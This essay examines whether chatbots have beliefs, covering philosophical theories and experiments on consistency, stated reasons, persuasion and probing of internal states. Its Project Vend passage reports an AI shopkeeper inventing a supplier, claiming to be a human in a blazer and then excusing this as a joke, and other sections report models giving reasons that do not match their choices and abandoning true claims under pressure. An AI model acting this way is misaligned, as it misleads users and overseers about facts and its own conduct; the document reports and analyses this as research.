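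Schwitzgebel's pattern includes feelings, and a chatbot may have none. In that case, he thinks, it could at best be an "in-between" believer, with one important part of the pattern but not another. His *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives a human example, someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but tends to act as if they weren't. It isn't quite right to say that this person has the belief, or that they lack it. Schwitzgebel has no strong objection to a theory that counts only behaviour. On such a theory, a chatbot could fully believe that Baikal is the deepest lake if using words in the right way were enough. If belief required bodily action, a robot might have beliefs, but a purely text-based model never could.

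The third theory is the interpretationism that Lederman and Mahowald relied on. The philosopher Curry summarizes it as the view that to believe is to be aptly interpretable as believing. Interpretationists don't require a believer to have any particular internal state, but they do require it to have desires. Taking an umbrella shows that a man expects rain only if he wants to stay dry. On this theory, a chatbot's "I believe" is therefore true only if the chatbot's behaviour as a whole makes sense as the pursuit of some goal, given what it takes to be true.

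### Shanahan's case against the word

Shanahan compares two short conversations. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he replies, "I think it's Burundi." She then asks BOT, an imaginary chatbot built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might say that both knew. Shanahan thinks this is harmless as shorthand, like saying that a phone thinks its owner is in the car park, but a mistake if she means that BOT knows it the way Bob does.

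Shanahan argues that attributing beliefs to the bare model is a category mistake, because the model only predicts which words follow which. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. We also know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", without thereby knowing any fact about the world. An encyclopedia contains the fact about Burundi too, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia literally believes that fact.

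BOT as a whole, including the software that manages the conversation, is the kind of thing that could have beliefs, but Shanahan denies that it has any because it cannot check what it prints. Bob, by contrast, can look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or argue it out with Alice. Shanahan holds that nothing counts as having beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in light of evidence from it.

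Grzankowski and colleagues answer objections like the one to the bare model much as Millière and Buckner did with their piano example. They argue that predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" can also be doing arithmetic, and that a neuroscientist could explain Bob's answer in terms of his neurons without showing that he doesn't believe it.

The objection about evidence is harder to answer, but it applies to some chatbots more than others. Shanahan wrote in 2022 about BOT, a simple question-answering system, and allowed that talk of belief becomes more compelling for a system that consults outside sources. A chatbot that looks up the depth of Lake Tanganyika and withdraws a mistaken claim about it can do some of what BOT could not. It still differs from Alice, who learned her language by living among other speakers, and Shanahan thinks this difference should make us cautious about attributing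 beliefs even to robots.

### Representation without action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have a folk psychology, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions people ordinarily use to explain each other's behaviour. They divide this into one question about internal representation and another about action.

They answer the first question with a fairly confident yes, after considering five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A system's internal states should carry information about the world and affect what the system does. The system should reason with them in familiar ways. Their structure should mirror the structure of what they represent, and they should have come from a selective process, such as evolution in animals. One of their main examples is a language model that experimenters trained on lists of moves in the board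 game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A probe could tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The experimenters had left out all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played those games equally well, so it had not simply memorised the games it was given.

None of this shows that the Othello model believes that a certain square is black. Goldstein and Levinstein say that a model could meet all five conditions and still behave in ways too disorganised for it to have beliefs and desires. A pure language model produces only text, which at first sight leaves it little scope for action. They think models' behaviour in games suggests plans and goals, but they do not find the evidence decisive. So they would expect something inside the chatbot to represent Baikal's depth, but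 would leave open whether the chatbot believes anything about it.

They also discuss an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton:

1. A system has a belief only if it ought to change that belief in response to strong evidence against it.
2. It ought to do so only if it can.
3. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it cannot change its beliefs.
4. So a language model has no beliefs.

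Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does respond to evidence within a conversation, for example when a user corrects it. They suggest that a model could therefore have short-lived beliefs in the activations that a prompt produces, even if the information stored in its weights doesn't count as belief. A user who tells a chatbot about a new survey of Lake Tanganyika may change what it says only for the rest of that conversation. This state is much more fragile than the teacher's opinion, which would last beyond the lesson.

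### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel expects the dispute about whether machines are conscious to last a long time, and meanwhile people will want to talk about what machines think. He therefore defines "belief\*", which is like belief except that it doesn't require conscious experience. A chatbot has the belief\* that Baikal is the deepest lake if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently says so when someone asks.
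- It often says so when this is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies it, denies what obviously follows from it, or claims not to know.
- When an obvious consequence of it matters to an answer, the chatbot commonly states that consequence or prepares to use it.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence to the contrary.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then worked out that the element must have atomic number 27, said that this was also iron, listed number 27 as cobalt, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thinks it probably had no belief\* about this. Another model, ChatGPT 4.5, sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. But he found models very stable on common knowledge, such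 as that Paris is the capital of France. The depth of Baikal is presumably more like the Paris example than the periodic table one. Both models are now old, and their successors may do better with the periodic table.

Inconsistent answers are weaker evidence against belief than they seem. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about Noah. The manganese mistake is more serious because the model contradicted itself within a single short answer, but it still doesn't show whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it.

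Chalmers's "quasi-belief" is a looser notion, defined the way interpretationists define belief itself. He argues that the systems we talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a claim one can accept without being an interpretationist. An engineer, for example, can ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux without first settling whether it has a mind. To the objection that models are too erratic to interpret in this way, Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on some subjects.

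Grzankowski and colleagues go further, arguing that a state that meets Fodor's conditions, which they call an "F-belief", is a real mental state even if human belief involves more, such as self-awareness or emotion. We say that dogs believe things without supposing that their beliefs are just like ours, and Grzankowski and colleagues think we can cautiously do the same for models that meet the conditions. They consider the objection that this is trivial, since anyone can define a word so that it applies to a chatbot, and reply that Fodor's conditions pick out something that was there to be discovered. This reply is plausible if the same kind of state explains a great deal about people, dogs and models. But a critic could grant that models have F-beliefs and still deny that F-belief is a kind of belief, just as a toy telephone is not a kind of telephone.

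### A new meaning or a false statement

Someone who denies that chatbots have beliefs could interpret a chatbot's statement "I believe that Lake Baikal is the deepest lake" in two ways. "Believe" could have its ordinary meaning, which would make the statement false. Or it could mean something different when a chatbot uses it, perhaps that the chatbot has some other state, a belief\*, in which case the statement may be true. The two views are easy to confuse because both imply that the user would be wrong to take the chatbot's words at face value.

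Whether "believe" keeps its ordinary meaning in a chatbot's output matters when someone disagrees with the chatbot. Suppose a teacher types, "You don't really believe that", and the chatbot prints, "I do believe it." If the word has its ordinary meaning in the reply, the two statements contradict each other and at most one is true. If it means something else there, both may be true.

The arguments for reference in the previous section favour the ordinary meaning. Burge's patient used "arthritis" for a pain in his thigh, but his word still meant arthritis, so what he said was false. If a chatbot's "believe" also gets its meaning from the community, it names the same state as the teacher's word, even if the chatbot misapplies it. A conceptual-role theorist can more easily say that the meaning has changed, but would have to find a difference in how the chatbot uses the word. A chatbot can also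 apply the word to a person and to itself in one sentence, such as "Ptolemy believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, but I believe the opposite". It would be strange for the word to change meaning halfway through.

Philosophers introduced the terms belief\*, quasi-belief and F-belief to describe models carefully. None of the definitions implies that "believe" has the new meaning when a model uses it, so the terms do not support the claim that the meaning has changed. Grzankowski and colleagues say that we can legitimately ascribe beliefs to models as long as we make clear that we mean the undemanding kind, but a chatbot's "I believe" comes with no such clarification.

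However, what everyone means by "belief" could change. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot nurse's assistant that goes to the drawer where it left some pills, unaware that someone has moved them. It would be natural to say that the robot believes the pills are still there, and tedious to pronounce the asterisk every time. He predicts that "belief" will gradually come to cover such cases, and that asking whether the robot really believes it will seem like a philosopher's quibble. The teacher and the chatbot would then mean the same thing by the word, as they do on the first view, but the chatbot's statement could be true.

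Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the way people readily talk about chatbots' beliefs is some evidence of what "belief" means, although scientists can overrule ordinary usage, as they did when they decided that kelp is not a plant. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people mean what they say literally. In an example from Shanahan, a phone owner says that the phone thinks they are in the car park, but does not mean literally that it has thoughts.

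People sometimes say "I believe" to hedge a claim more than to describe their own minds. When Bob says "I think it's Burundi" because he is often wrong about such things, Alice learns mainly that the answer is probably Burundi and that she might want to check. A chatbot's "I believe" can give a user the same warning if the chatbot uses the phrase more often when it is likely to be wrong. But training can make the phrase a poor guide to the likelihood of error. Shanahan remarks that once developers have adjusted a model using people's ratings, its output is in effect a likely continuation that the raters would approve of. If the raters liked modest-sounding answers, the model may print "I believe" before claims that are certain.

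### What "I" could refer to

"I" normally refers to whoever is speaking. An automated voice at a railway station may say "I am sorry to announce that the 10.15 is cancelled", but passengers take the message to come from the railway company and the "I" to be a politeness. A chatbot's "I" might work the same way, but users ask chatbots what they meant and get answers, which is a reason to look for a speaker.

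"I" might refer to the model's trained weights. The weights explain why a chatbot tells pupils in Leeds and Lima the same thing about Lake Baikal. But the same weights may, at the same moment, produce one conversation that argues for a Sunday opening and another that argues against it. If "I" referred to the weights in both, the two conversations would attribute contradictory views to the same thing. "I" also could not refer to the weights in "I remember that you're allergic to nuts", because the weights did not change when the user mentioned the allergy.

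The hardware is a worse candidate for what "I" refers to. In a passage that Keeling and Street quote, Birch says that a data centre in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation, one in Virginia the next, and one in Texas the third. If "I" referred to the machine, "as I said earlier" would usually be false. Birch concludes that the lasting companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion, because only the written record continues from one step to the next.

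Chalmers's candidate, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, fits "as I said earlier" much better. A conversation can remain one thing while the machines running it change, just as a phone call remains one call when the phone moves between masts. Chalmers compares this to the TV series *Severance*, in which office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home. The same body seems to house two people, much as one set of weights supports many conversations. Chalmers's candidate also suits Goldstein and Levinstein's reply to Helton, since the conversation, not the weights, can respond to new evidence.

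A conversation can contain more than one speaker. If a user asks for a debate between a believer and an atheist, the chatbot will print "I believe in God" and "I don't" within a few lines. Each "I" seems to refer to a different character, and neither view can be attributed to the conversation as a whole. Shanahan treats the assistant itself as a role the model plays.

According to Shanahan, a model can role-play "a whole distribution of characters" at once. The text so far may fit several of them, and rerunning the conversation from the same point might produce an answer from a slightly different one.

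Whether a played character can believe anything depends partly on who is playing it. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons and Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from what Roberta believes about the Queen and from Roberta's wish to keep the game going. He can predict it just as well from the Queen's wish to keep order at court, which might seem to commit an interpretationist to giving the Queen a mind. But Roberta's beliefs and wishes also explain what happens when she steps out of character, so giving the characters minds as well as the players explains nothing more.

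Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no single mind behind it. Many copies of a model, or several different models, may contribute to one character, and they cite early evidence that outside of conversations a trained assistant behaves much like a base model, with no psychology of its own. They also argue that the user doesn't make the character up, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does with a volleyball he calls Wilson. Two users can test their predictions about the character against what it goes on to say, whereas two castaways separately predicting Wilson's moods would have no reason to agree. They conclude that the character plausibly has beliefs of its own, and that these can last through a conversation whichever machines are involved.

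Their argument assumes interpretationism, which they do not try to prove. It also requires that a character's beliefs and desires predict its words better than anything else does, which may not always be true. Shanahan imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump, whom a chatbot describes as "a well-known politician" because the raters had instructions to favour neutral answers. Anyone who knew about the instructions could predict that description without considering what the character thinks of Frump.

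### The shopkeeper in the blazer

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Schwitzgebel had asked the same model about manganese. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) quotes from the model's instructions for the shop, which began by describing it as the owner of a vending machine. The staff called it Claudius.

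According to The Decoder, on 31 March Claudius described dealings with Sarah, a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier, and later claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders personally, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Futurism reports that when employees reminded it that it was an AI and could not do this, it tried to call security. All Global News' *Claude AI as a Business Owner* adds that it told the guards they would find it by the vending machine in those clothes, although its instructions identified it as an AI agent.

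Who was supposed to be wearing the blazer? The answer depends on what "I" referred to:

| What "I" referred to | The statement about the delivery |
|---|---|
| The weights or the hardware | False, since neither can wear a blazer or carry an order |
| The conversation | False, for the same reason |
| A character with a mind but no body | False, though the character may have believed it |
| A human character in a story | True in the story, as it is true in the stories that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street |
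| A real man in a blazer | Empty, since there was no such man |

The last reading is the least plausible. If a patient who thinks he is Napoleon says "I won the Battle of Austerlitz", he is making a false claim about himself, because "I" refers to the person speaking, whoever he thinks he is. By the same rule, Claudius's "I" referred to the speaker that produced the message, if there was one, even if Claudius described that speaker as a man in a blazer.

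The fictional reading has more in its favour, but Claudius's statement about the delivery was still false, whether "I" referred to the weights, the conversation or a character. All Global News quotes the researchers as saying that Claudius seemed to "snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human". But Roberta and Callum both know that they are playing a game, and Callum does not expect the Queen to bring him a drink, whereas Claudius's customers had placed orders, and the employees objected to what it said instead of playing along. A confidence trickster who rings a shop and says "I'm the courier, I'll be there at ten" is also playing a part, and his statement is false in the same way.

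Claudius might nevertheless have believed it. It met some of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\*. It repeated the claim and inferred from it that the guards could find a man in a blazer by the vending machine. It also kept to the story after employees had given it strong evidence against it, as people with firm beliefs sometimes do. But it abandoned the story soon afterwards, when it realised that it was April Fool's Day.

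The reports differ on what Claudius said after the date came up. Futurism reported that it tried to pass the whole episode off as a joke, which would mean it had never believed it was human. The Decoder reported that it claimed to be the victim of an April Fool's prank, which would mean it had believed this because someone had tricked it. Neither version is good evidence of Claudius's state when it promised to deliver the orders, because there had been no prank and the explanation appeared only after the date came up. Experimenters who study introspection in models try to avoid this problem by first creating a known internal state and then asking the model about it.

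## Tests that question models for stable beliefs

Claudius's message about a blazer is weak evidence of a belief, because on most theories a belief affects much of what the believer says and does. Experimenters can look for these effects by asking a model many questions and checking whether its answers are consistent with each other.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the interpretationist idea that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it does. They ask whether an observer who has seen some of a model's answers can predict the rest by assuming that they all reflect a single degree of belief.

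In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. It gets a short profile from a US health survey, with facts such as the patient's age, body mass index and whether they have diabetes. It then answers sixteen questions about each patient:

- Three questions ask how likely the disease is, as a number, on a five-point scale, and as a choice between five ranges.
- One asks simply whether to screen the patient.
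- Four give a rule, which is to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%.
- Four offer a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Four say that missing a sick patient is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as screening a healthy one.

The rules, bets and costs have matching thresholds. A bet that wins two points or loses one gains points on average only if the chance of disease is above one-third. Someone who only wants to maximize points should therefore accept it for the same patients they would screen under the 33.3% rule.

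Smolin and Wilder also had models judge whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. They used 500 cases of each kind and nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The method has five steps:

1. Assume that the model has one degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1, that a given patient has the disease.
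2. Assume that *z* affects every answer in a simple way. The probability that the model states should equal *z* on average, with some scatter. For a yes-or-no question, log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of *z*, where β is positive. A higher *z* therefore always makes "yes" more likely.
3. Use the model's answers about some of the patients to estimate α and β for each question.
4. For a new patient, take some of the answers, such as the three about probability, and work out which values of *z* would make them likely.
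5. Use those values to predict the remaining answers, and compare the predictions with what the model actually answered.

A good fit is evidence about belief only if the formula is simple, because a single number could encode any set of answers with a complicated enough decoding rule.

An invented example shows how an answer about a bet can help predict a medical decision. Suppose *z* can only be 10%, 20% or 50%, each equally likely before the model answers anything. Suppose also that we get the odds of a "yes" by dividing the odds of disease by the odds at the question's threshold and squaring the result. If *z* is 50%, the odds of disease are 1. The bet that gains two points has a threshold of one-third, where the odds are ½. Dividing gives 2 and squaring gives odds of 4, so the model should accept the bet four times out of five.

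Now suppose the model declines this bet, and we want to know whether it will screen the same patient under the 20% rule.

| Possible value of *z* | Chance of declining the bet | Probability of this *z* after it declines | Chance of screening under the 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 49% | 16% |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 94% |

Each figure in the third column is the chance of declining divided by the total of the three chances. Weighting the last column by these figures gives a 38% chance that the model will screen the patient. The forecast was 54% before the model answered the question about the bet, and would have risen to 82% if the model had accepted. If the model's bets had nothing to do with its screening decisions, forecasts like these would be no better than assuming the same chance for every patient.

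For the most capable models, when a model had answered two cases differently, the real forecasts put them in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecasts also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two kinds of question, such as rules and costs, and applied it to the third, and when they did the same with the three subjects. Adding a second number alongside *z* made almost no difference. The weaker models were much harder to predict.

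### Whether the number is a state of the model

A good forecast does not show that one internal state lies behind the answers. If sixteen competent doctors each answered one of the sixteen questions about an elderly patient with diabetes, their answers would also fit together, even though the doctors would not share a state of mind, because the patient's age and diabetes would push all of them towards "yes". The model, too, could be working out the risk afresh for each question.

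Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments helps with this problem by keeping the patient's profile the same, so the profile can't explain why answers about a case vary. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about one case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

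This result suggests that degrees of belief can differ between conversations with the same model. That fits Chalmers's view that "I" refers to something tied to a conversation better than it fits the view that "I" refers to the weights. But the answers may have only the written reasoning in common, which the model processes again each time it answers. Researchers would need to examine the model's activations to find out whether anything inside it also stays the same.

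This gap matters less on a theory that identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions. If the model reliably answers as someone who thought the disease 20% likely would, it has a large part of the pattern, however it produces the answers. Fodor's theory requires an internal state with the right effects, so for him the forecasts are at most a reason to look for such a state.

### Probabilities that don't add up

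Someone who is 70% sure that Baikal is the deepest lake should be 30% sure that it isn't. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, cite their own earlier work suggesting that models cannot report degrees of belief that satisfy basic rules of probability like this one. Smolin and Wilder mention similar findings by others but point out that people break these rules too.

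A model could break the rules and still have something like a degree of belief. A weak model's stated probability can rise and fall with its decisions without being the number it acts on. Smolin and Wilder estimated how high *z* had to be before each model was more likely to answer "yes" than "no". For weaker models, this threshold depended on the wording and was often higher for a bet than for an equivalent rule. They note that caution about losing could explain a reluctance to bet.

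GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of this effect, and its thresholds were close to the ones in the instructions. For the best models, the answer to one question asking for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. So when a capable model says "I'm about 60% sure", that may be a good guide to what it will do, at least in decisions of this kind. The same statement is a much less useful guide when it comes from a weak model.

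### Reasons that don't match choices

Freedman and Toni tested whether the reason a chatbot gives for a choice is the one that best explains its choices. They had models choose between two imaginary options, such as two drugs, and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for the drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

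Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Suppose these weights were 3 for efficacy, 2 for safety and 1 for adherence. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and adherence, and drug B is one level better on safety, A wins by 4 points to 2, and efficacy contributes most. A model that chose A and named adherence would have made the predicted choice but given the wrong reason.

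On new problems the weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the models named the attribute that contributed most only 61.0% of the time. Picking one of the four attributes at random would give 25%, but a model could beat that without knowing anything about its own choice, by naming an attribute on which the chosen option was better. Still, the models were not naming attributes arbitrarily. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

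The stated reason differed from the inferred one 42.0% of the time when two attributes contributed almost equally, compared with 11.0% when one attribute was clearly ahead. To test which reason better explained the model's choice, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases of disagreement and removed the information about one attribute. Removing the attribute they had inferred changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%.

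A model's choices can therefore follow a stable pattern that the model describes badly. If a chatbot says "I chose this drug because I believe it's safer", the choice may be consistent with its other choices even if the stated reason is wrong. Freedman and Toni call such patterns "superficial beliefs", and they stress that their evidence comes from artificial choices between pairs of options. They also used fairly small models. Since Smolin and Wilder found that coherence improves with capability, the best current models might describe their own choices more accurately.

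### Giving up that the Earth is round

Nobody in these experiments tried to argue the models out of their answers. Some human beliefs are very hard to change by argument, partly because so much else depends on them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models have such beliefs, using five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

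In each conversation, a model first affirmed the claim, and then the experimenters pressed it to give the claim up. They argued that the model only repeats its training data, appealed to trust and friendship, and used its earlier concessions against it, but they offered no evidence against the claim itself. They counted the model as having given up the claim if it endorsed the opposite or suspended judgement.

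The tests covered eight models in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. All sixteen gave way in at least one conversation, the older models usually within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted appeals to friendship and gave way only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything.

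This need not contradict Smolin and Wilder's picture of capable models with stable degrees of belief, because a model's answers can fit together when nobody is arguing with it and still change when someone does. The experiment also sets a very demanding standard, since each model had five conversations about each claim and failed if it gave way in any of them. Sokol and colleagues do not report how often models gave way, so a model that did so once would look the same as one that did so every time. They also say in one place that conversations stopped at the first reversal and in another that all ran for twenty turns, which makes it hard to tell how often models returned to their first answer.

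There is also no human comparison. After an hour with a determined sceptic, a tired student might say "Fine, for all I know 2 + 2 is 5", and later count her change correctly. We would conclude that she had wanted to end the conversation, not that she had stopped believing in arithmetic.

A better test would be to ask the model further questions after it has given in. If a model that has printed "The Earth is flat" still plans a flight from Santiago to Sydney along the short route near Antarctica, it has changed little beyond that sentence. If it plans the flight for a flat Earth, it might have changed its belief, or it might be playing along more thoroughly. Sokol and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o then described the sun circling above a flat Earth like a lamp, and they accept that this could be mere supposition.

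### "I believe", "she believes" and "she knows"

Questions can also test whether a model uses the word "believe" as people do. If a pupil says "I believe that Lake Superior is the deepest lake", we can conclude that she believes it, even though the claim is false. We couldn't conclude that she knows it if she said "I know" instead, because nobody can know something false.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, wrote 13,000 questions about such inferences and put them to fifteen models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. One task states "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks "Do I believe that?" about the same claim, so the right answer is always yes. When the claim was false, the models answered correctly only 54.4% of the time, compared with about 81% when the false belief belonged to someone else. Suzgun and colleagues also concluded that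 models do not firmly grasp that only truths can be known.

In 2025 they published results for 24 models as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. Newer models had improved more on other people's false beliefs than on the user's:

| | User's false beliefs | Other people's false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 52.5% | 79% |
| Newer models | 62.6% | 95% |

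Two models that are now old, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, confirmed far more of the user's true beliefs than false ones. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the true beliefs but only 64.4% of the false ones, and DeepSeek R1 confirmed over 90% of the true beliefs but only 14.4% of the false ones.

It is more likely that these models misunderstood the question than that "believe" means one thing to them after "she" and another after "I". People rarely need to ask what they believe, so someone who types "I believe that Lake Superior is the deepest lake. Do I believe that?" may seem to be asking whether they are right.

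Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They repeated the first-person task with ten openly available models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using "believe" and seventeen other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models did 14 points better on false claims. We should expect this reversal if the models were checking whether the claims were true, because it is right to doubt a false claim.

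Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check the facts. Combined accuracy on false claims for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. Telling the models they must check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore often draw the right inference from "I believe" when given clear instructions about the question. They still got almost a fifth of these very easy questions wrong, and Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models.

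Models' good results on other people's beliefs also come from an easy task, because the prompt states what the person believes. In a harder test, a character in a story misses an event, such as someone moving her keys, and the model has to work out what she believes. According to *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), studies commonly find that models respond to some extent to what the character knows, but do worse than people and often fail when the story changes slightly.

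### Saying something and not believing it

"I believe" is also connected to plain statements, because someone who states something presents herself as believing it. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The sentence could be true, since people forget things, but the speaker denies a belief she has just presented herself as having.

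In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve models recognise this absurdity. Eleven were openly available models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. The models judged whether a woman called Robin made sense when she sincerely said things such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, they accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions. People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order.

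The models responded to context as well as wording. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add her own comment, so it makes sense for her to say that she doesn't believe it. Among models using extended reasoning, this change raised acceptance of what she says by 53 percentage points on average, but acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6.

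Zheng and colleagues then tested for a deeper kind of consistency. They asked the models what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, what situation she might be in, given what she had said. In one situation, she has good evidence that something is true but believes it is false. For example, she might have read the engineers' report on a glass walkway and still be convinced it will break. The Gemma models, Haiku and most of the Qwen models ruled out her saying "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that" in that situation. But when given this sentence first, the same models accepted the situation as a possible explanation for it.

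Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling a rule about Moore's paradox rather than reasoning about what Robin believes. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. These mentions are weaker evidence than the mismatch, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and a philosophy student would probably mention Moore too.

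For a conceptual-role theorist, the role of "believe" includes both the sentences a speaker would reject and the ones she would use. These models reject roughly the right sentences, but they don't expect Robin to speak in the way they interpret her. On this view, their use of the word has much of its ordinary role but not all of it. How far they fall short of people is unclear without human answers to the same pairs of questions.

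### Why consistent answers don't establish reference

A future model that did perfectly on all these tests could still, like Oscar, have a duplicate on Twin Earth that gave the same answers about a different illness. Smolin and Wilder's method would find the same *z* for both. The formula contains only numbers, and we call *z* a degree of belief about kidney disease because of what the words in the questions mean to us.

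The tests of "believe" have the same limit. They can show that a model connects the word with stating, doubting and knowing in the usual way. On a role theory, this is direct evidence about what the model means by it. But on Burge's view, even a model that failed the tests could mean belief by "believe", as his patient meant arthritis by "arthritis".

The experiment on core beliefs depends on the model's words referring to the same things throughout. A model that outputs "The Earth is round" and later "The Earth is flat" has reversed its position only if "the Earth" refers to the same planet both times.

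## Tests that read and alter a model's internal states

Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's answers from a single number, but they had to infer that number from its other answers. They can instead use probes to look for a corresponding state in the model's activations.

### Reading a state and then editing it

Training a probe requires a large set of labelled inputs. Suppose experimenters want to know whether a model registers that the subject of a sentence is plural. They run thousands of sentences with singular or plural subjects through the model and record the activations at one layer. They train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone, and test it on new sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone thinks a claim is true.

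The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, and the probe had learned the weights 2 and −1. If "people" produces the activations (4, 1), its score is 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7. If "person" produces (1, 3), its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. The probe classifies positive scores as plural and negative ones as singular.

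If a probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about the subject, but the model may not use it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. If an organism's neurons differed slightly in colour, their colours might happen to correspond to something in its surroundings. The colours still wouldn't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

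An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. In the invented example, subtracting twice the probe's weights, (4, −2), from the activations for "people" gives (0, 3), which has a score of −3. If the most likely next word after "people" then changes from "are" to "is", later layers were using the information the probe found. The change has to be the one the experimenters predicted, because a clumsy edit could make any model print gibberish.

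### A board inside a model that saw only moves

The best-known work combining the two methods is on the Othello model, which Goldstein and Levinstein use as an example. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times since the players placed them.

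Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same type as GPT-2 on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The games were given as lists of moves, which did not state that E3 is next to E4 or that discs have colours. After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

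Their best probe's 1.7% error rate should be compared with the error rate of about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random weights. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time, but that baseline is too easy to beat because even a random network preserves some information about the moves.

Li and colleagues then chose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network began to predict moves that would be legal if E6 were black. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives figures for 1,000 such tests. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without any edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' edit. The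 edit worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling games from its training.

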